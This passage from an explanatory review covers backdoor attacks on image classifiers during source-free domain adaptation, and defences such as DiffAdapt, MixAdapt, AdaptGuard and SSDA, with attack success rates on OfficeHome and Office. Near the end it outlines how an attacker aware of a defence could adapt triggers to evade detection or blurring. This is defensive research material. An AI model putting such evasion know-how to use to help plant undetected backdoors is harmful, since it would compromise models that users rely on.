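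The user first adapts the model in the usual way, which may plant the backdoor. The user then adds noise to each training image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Averaging these changes over all the images with the same pseudo-label gives a weight for each class:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = k} d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the change for image $i$, $\hat y_i$ is its pseudo-label and $n_k$ is the number of images with pseudo-label $k$. The user then adapts the model again, weighting each image by the weight of its class.

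Suppose ten images are pseudo-labelled as the target class. Eight carry the trigger and have a change of 0.05, and two are clean and have a change of 0.30. The class's weight is the average change, (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.30) / 10 = 0.10. If the other classes average 0.30, the target class counts a third as much. The weight applies to the whole class, so the two clean images lose influence along with the poisoned ones.

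This way, the user doesn't have to identify individual poisoned images, which is hard without labels. But an unpoisoned class could also lose weight if the model finds it easy. And a small number of poisoned images barely changes the average. With one triggered image and nine clean ones, the weight would be 0.275, which is almost normal.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on OfficeHome.

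| Trigger | Algorithm | No defence | DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | SHOT | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Perturbation | NRC | 48.6 | 1.7 |
| Blended picture | SHOT | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| Blended picture | NRC | 86.9 | 66.6 |

DiffAdapt almost eliminates the perturbation trigger's effect, but the blended picture still works on about two thirds of test images. On Office and miniDomainNet, DiffAdapt weakens the perturbation less completely, leaving an ASR of 6% to 20%. Adapting twice roughly doubles the computation.

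Sheng and colleagues present DiffAdapt as generally better than the older defences they tested, but fine-pruning did better in some cases. In its original form, fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, then retrains the model on labelled clean data. Against the perturbation on miniDomainNet with NRC, it left an ASR of 9.1%, compared with DiffAdapt's 14.5%. Against the blended picture on OfficeHome with SHOT, it left 63.3%, compared with DiffAdapt's 69.6%, so neither defence would protect a user in that case.

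### Why might the blended picture survive?

The noise test may not detect the blended cartoon. A perturbation computed to resemble the target class could make the model so confident that noise barely changes its predictions. If the model is less confident about images with the cartoon, noise would change those predictions by a normal amount and the target class would keep its weight. Comparing the average change in predictions for the two kinds of poisoned images would test this.

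The cartoon might also be so easy to learn that the model learns it despite the lower weight. In the toy example, a stronger trigger feature gave a stronger push towards the trigger, so a feature three times as strong would make up for cutting the weight to a third. DiffAdapt also keeps all the poisoned images in the training set, so the model can still learn from them, only more slowly.

The two triggers probably also differed in size and strength, which may explain some of the gap. Sheng and colleagues describe the noise as Gaussian in the method but as uniform in the experimental settings, so it is unclear which kind they used.

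### Exchanging backgrounds

The 2024 version of the study proposed MixAdapt, which spreads the trigger to images of other classes so that it no longer points to one class. The clean source model first assigns a pseudo-label to each image. A technique called Grad-CAM then shows which parts of the image support that label, and MixAdapt treats the rest as background. During adaptation, each image $x_i$ exchanges some of its background with another image $x_j$:

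$$\bar x_i = (1-\omega m_i)\,x_i + \omega m_j\,x_j$$

The mask $m$ is close to 1 in the background and close to 0 on the object. The weight $\omega$ is 0.3 on OfficeHome and DomainNet and 0.4 on Office. Where both masks are 1, the mixing is the same as plain MixUp, so the trigger fades in its own image and a faint copy appears in the other. A trigger on the object keeps its full strength.

One exchange can't introduce triggers to all the target samples, although Sheng and colleagues describe it that way. If 2.5% of the images carry the trigger, only about 2.5% receive a faint copy in each pass through the data. That is still roughly one faint copy for every poisoned image, usually on an image from another class, and the copies reach different images in later passes.

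The table shows the ASR in per cent with pseudo-label selection. The Office averages for the blended picture, and for the perturbation with SHOT and MixAdapt, were calculated from the individual results.

| Benchmark and algorithm | Blended, no defence | Blended, MixAdapt | Perturbation, no defence | Perturbation, MixAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, SHOT | 75.9 | 35.5 | 60.3 | 29.6 |
| Office, NRC | 48.6 | 21.0 | 45.3 | 20.2 |
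| OfficeHome, SHOT | 29.7 | 9.9 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

On Office, MixAdapt cut the success of both triggers by about half. On OfficeHome, it cut the blended picture's success by two thirds and the perturbation's by 85%. So the large gap between the triggers under DiffAdapt doesn't hold for blended pictures in general. These figures can't show which defence is better, because the undefended attack was much stronger in 2025.

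MixAdapt also adds little computing time, since the user computes the masks only once. With SHOT on OfficeHome, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points under the blended attack and 1.2 points under the perturbation attack. With NRC under the perturbation attack, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points on both Office and OfficeHome, far less than plain MixUp did.

Sheng and colleagues tested the other hand-made triggers on one task each. MixAdapt reduced the BadNets corner patches from 35.2% to 2.8%, the Jerry Mouse blend from 25.1% to 3.3% and the SIG wave from 27.6% to 14.0%. Corner patches usually lie in the background, which MixAdapt exchanges. The wave may have survived better because it repeats across the whole image, so the part on the object is enough for the network to recognise it.

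### Copying only the clean behaviour of a suspect model

AdaptGuard is a defence against a malicious model supplier. The user trains a new network, the student, to imitate the source model's predictions on the clean target images (distillation), and discards the source model's weights. The student starts from standard ImageNet weights with a random final layer. After distillation, it replaces the source model as the starting point for SHOT or NRC. Because the target images don't contain the trigger, the student isn't trained on the source model's responses to it.

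Distillation alone doesn't protect against universal perturbations, which can fool even networks that have no backdoor. Sheng and colleagues therefore also train the student on adversarially perturbed copies of the images. They raise the limit on these perturbations gradually from zero to 4 levels per pixel, because strong ones would disrupt a student that has learned little.

An experiment on one OfficeHome task, from artistic images to product photographs, compared distillation alone with the full method, which also uses perturbed copies. On images with the blended picture, distillation alone raised accuracy from 43.4% to 56.7%, and the full method raised it to 58.3%. On images with the image-by-image perturbation, distillation alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 47.9%, while the full method raised it to 76.6%.

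The table gives accuracy in per cent on attacked images, averaged over OfficeHome, so here a higher figure means a better defence.

| Attack | SHOT | AdaptGuard, then SHOT | NRC | AdaptGuard, then NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-by-image perturbation | 44.9 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| GAP perturbation | 40.5 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 65.5 |
| Blended picture | 30.6 | 51.7 | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| SIG wave | 32.3 | 62.4 | 24.2 | 60.6 |

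With AdaptGuard, the models scored between 67% and 69% on clean images, about 3 to 4 points lower than without it. Adding the perturbations lowered accuracy by at most about 3 more points, but blending in the cartoon still lowered it by 16 or 17. The cartoon also obscures the photograph, which may cause some of that loss even without a backdoor. Testing a model with no backdoor on the same blended images would show how much.

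The simpler method of adding adversarial examples to the adaptation sometimes works better than AdaptGuard. With NRC on Office, the simpler method gave 78.6% accuracy against the GAP perturbation, compared with 76.1% for AdaptGuard. It did much worse against the blended picture, at 42.1% compared with 59.8%.

### Removing suspicious channels

CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning) needs no data. It removes channels (the groups of weights that each produce one filter's output) whose output can change unusually strongly in response to a small change in input. The method is based on the idea that a backdoored network has to amplify the trigger somewhere. When *SSDA* applied it to an adapted OfficeHome model, the ASR of the BadNets patch fell from 99.6% to 15.0%, but clean accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 56.5%.

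SSDA uses a similar test but prunes before adaptation, so that the model can recover during tuning. It measures each channel's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the channel's weights can amplify an input. It then sets a channel's weights to zero if

$$\sigma > \mu + \gamma\sqrt{v}$$

where $\sigma$ is the channel's spectral norm, and $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the norms in that layer. The experiments use $\gamma = 1$. If a layer has five channels with norms of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3, so SSDA removes only the last channel.

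Pruning this way damages the model badly. When SHOT adapted a pruned model from artistic images to clip art, accuracy was only 10.8%. SSDA therefore first adapts an unpruned copy with SHOT, then trains the pruned model on that copy's pseudo-labels. The unpruned copy still has the backdoor, but as in AdaptGuard, the clean target images don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor should not affect the labels.

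During this training, SSDA also penalises large spectral norms. Computing these norms repeatedly is slow, so it uses a substitute, $\mathrm{trace}(A^{\top}A)$, where $A$ holds a channel's weights. This trace is the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty amounts to strong weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights small. The trace is always at least the square of the norm, so reducing it limits how much a channel can amplify its input. Contrary to the published lemma, the trace can be smaller than the norm itself when weights are small. For example, a single weight of 0.5 has a norm of 0.5 and a trace of 0.25.

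The table gives the ASR in per cent with SSDA, over six tasks on each benchmark. The averages were calculated from the individual results.

| Trigger | OfficeHome, average | OfficeHome, highest | Office, average | Office, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Blended picture | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 31.7 |
| WaNet warping | 4.4 | 14.3 | 29.0 | 56.0 |

Without the defence, the averages were between 71% and 92%. The defence changed clean accuracy by less than half a point, but it can make training take up to twice as long. With the defence, the patch and the blended picture succeeded on OfficeHome about as often as one would expect with a classifier that has no backdoor, if the test includes images already in the target class.

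WaNet was the hardest trigger to remove, especially on small target domains. Its ASR remained about 55% when the target was DSLR photographs, but was less than 4% on the larger Amazon domain. The penalty acts over fewer training steps on a small domain, which may explain the difference.

It is unclear how much each part of SSDA contributes. The published comparison starts from the undefended results for BadNets but ends with figures that match the results for WaNet, so the drop between them doesn't measure SSDA's effect on a single trigger.

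### What if the attacker knows the defence?

The main experiments on these four defences use attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A model supplier who knew about SSDA could, for example, look for a backdoor that doesn't produce large spectral norms. The defences may therefore be less effective against a determined attacker than they were in these experiments.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on labelled training that are designed to evade detectors that look for differences between clean and poisoned images inside the network. One method is to put the trigger on some images that keep their correct labels, so that the network learns a less conspicuous link between the trigger and the target class. Another is to train with a weak or partial trigger and use the full one only at test time. Neither method requires false labels, so a supplier of unlabelled images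 could try both. However, both also weaken what the model learns about the trigger, so it might not learn the backdoor during adaptation.

Mo and colleagues propose a stronger detector. At each layer of the network, it checks how close an image is to other images of the predicted class. A triggered image tends to start near its true class and move towards the target class in later layers. They report that more than 90% of the images flagged by the detector were malicious, even under attacks designed to evade detection. But the detector uses labelled images, so it has the same problem as the standard defences.

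### Can defences detect a fixed pattern?

Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard trigger against seven defences in labelled training. None reliably detected or removed it, even though every poisoned image contained the same pattern.

ABL assumes that a network learns poisoned images unusually quickly. The checkerboard images were no easier to learn than clean ones, and the ASR after the defence was 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on 100 ImageNet classes. FT-SAM, which retrains the model on a small clean dataset while penalising neurons with large weights, left ASRs of 94.8% and 83.5%. SSDA also penalises large weights, so it may be similarly ineffective against these images. *SSDA*'s tests do not rule this out, because they used only triggers planted with false labels.

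PoisonSpot, designed for clean-label attacks, found 5% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images but wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones. FREAK, which looks for triggers made of fine detail, did better when screening test images, catching 49% of those with the trigger and wrongly flagging 14% of the rest. If ten in every thousand inputs carried the trigger, FREAK would catch about five and raise about 137 false alarms.

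These results don't apply directly to model adaptation. Only 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images carried the checkerboard, whereas the data supplier in Sheng and colleagues' main experiments poisons a whole class, which should give a detector more to find. But several of the seven defences used clean reference images, which the user of an adapted model may not have.

Yang and colleagues also tested a filter designed with knowledge of the trigger pattern. It estimates the strength of the checkerboard in an image and subtracts the pattern at that strength. The ASR fell to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 53.3% on the ImageNet classes, but doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 89.2% and 84.6%. This may be because the trigger is weaker where pixels reach pure black or white, so subtracting the same amount everywhere leaves traces that grow with the trigger's strength.

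Blurring removed most of the original checkerboard's effect, but an attacker who expects blurring can use larger squares. On the ImageNet classes, squares of 2 × 2 pixels and 25% more poisoned images gave an ASR of 53–56% under moderate or strong blur. Making the test trigger 1.5 times as strong raised the ASR to about 84%. A filter for one known pattern therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can change the pattern.

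### What a user can check

No defence stops every trigger, so a user should find out where the model and the images came from. It helps to group the images by the source model's predictions and count the suppliers in each group, because even a dataset with many contributors may have one class that comes almost entirely from a single person, who could then poison that class.

A simple way to check the same groups for fixed overlays is to resize the images in a group to the same dimensions and average them. Suppose a group has 78 photographs, about as many as the data supplier poisons in an average OfficeHome training set, and all contain a cartoon blended in at a weight of 0.2. If a pixel typically varies by 60 levels between photographs, blending and averaging reduce that variation to about 5 levels, while the cartoon's black and white areas still differ by 51, so the cartoon should be clearly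 visible. Averaging would not reveal a trigger whose position varies or a slight warping of the image.

A user with a second, independent source of images can also adapt one copy of the model to each collection and compare the two copies' predictions on the same test images, including some from both collections. If one supplier has put a trigger on a class, the predictions may differ more than expected on that supplier's images. Matching predictions prove little if both collections originally came from the same place, or if the source model already had a backdoor.

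Before relying on a defence, the user can add known triggers to a copy of the data and see how much the defence removes. The test should include at least a patch, a blended picture, a repeating pattern and a universal perturbation, because DiffAdapt would look excellent if tested only on universal perturbations. It should also measure accuracy on triggered images, because a model with a low ASR can still misclassify them in other ways.
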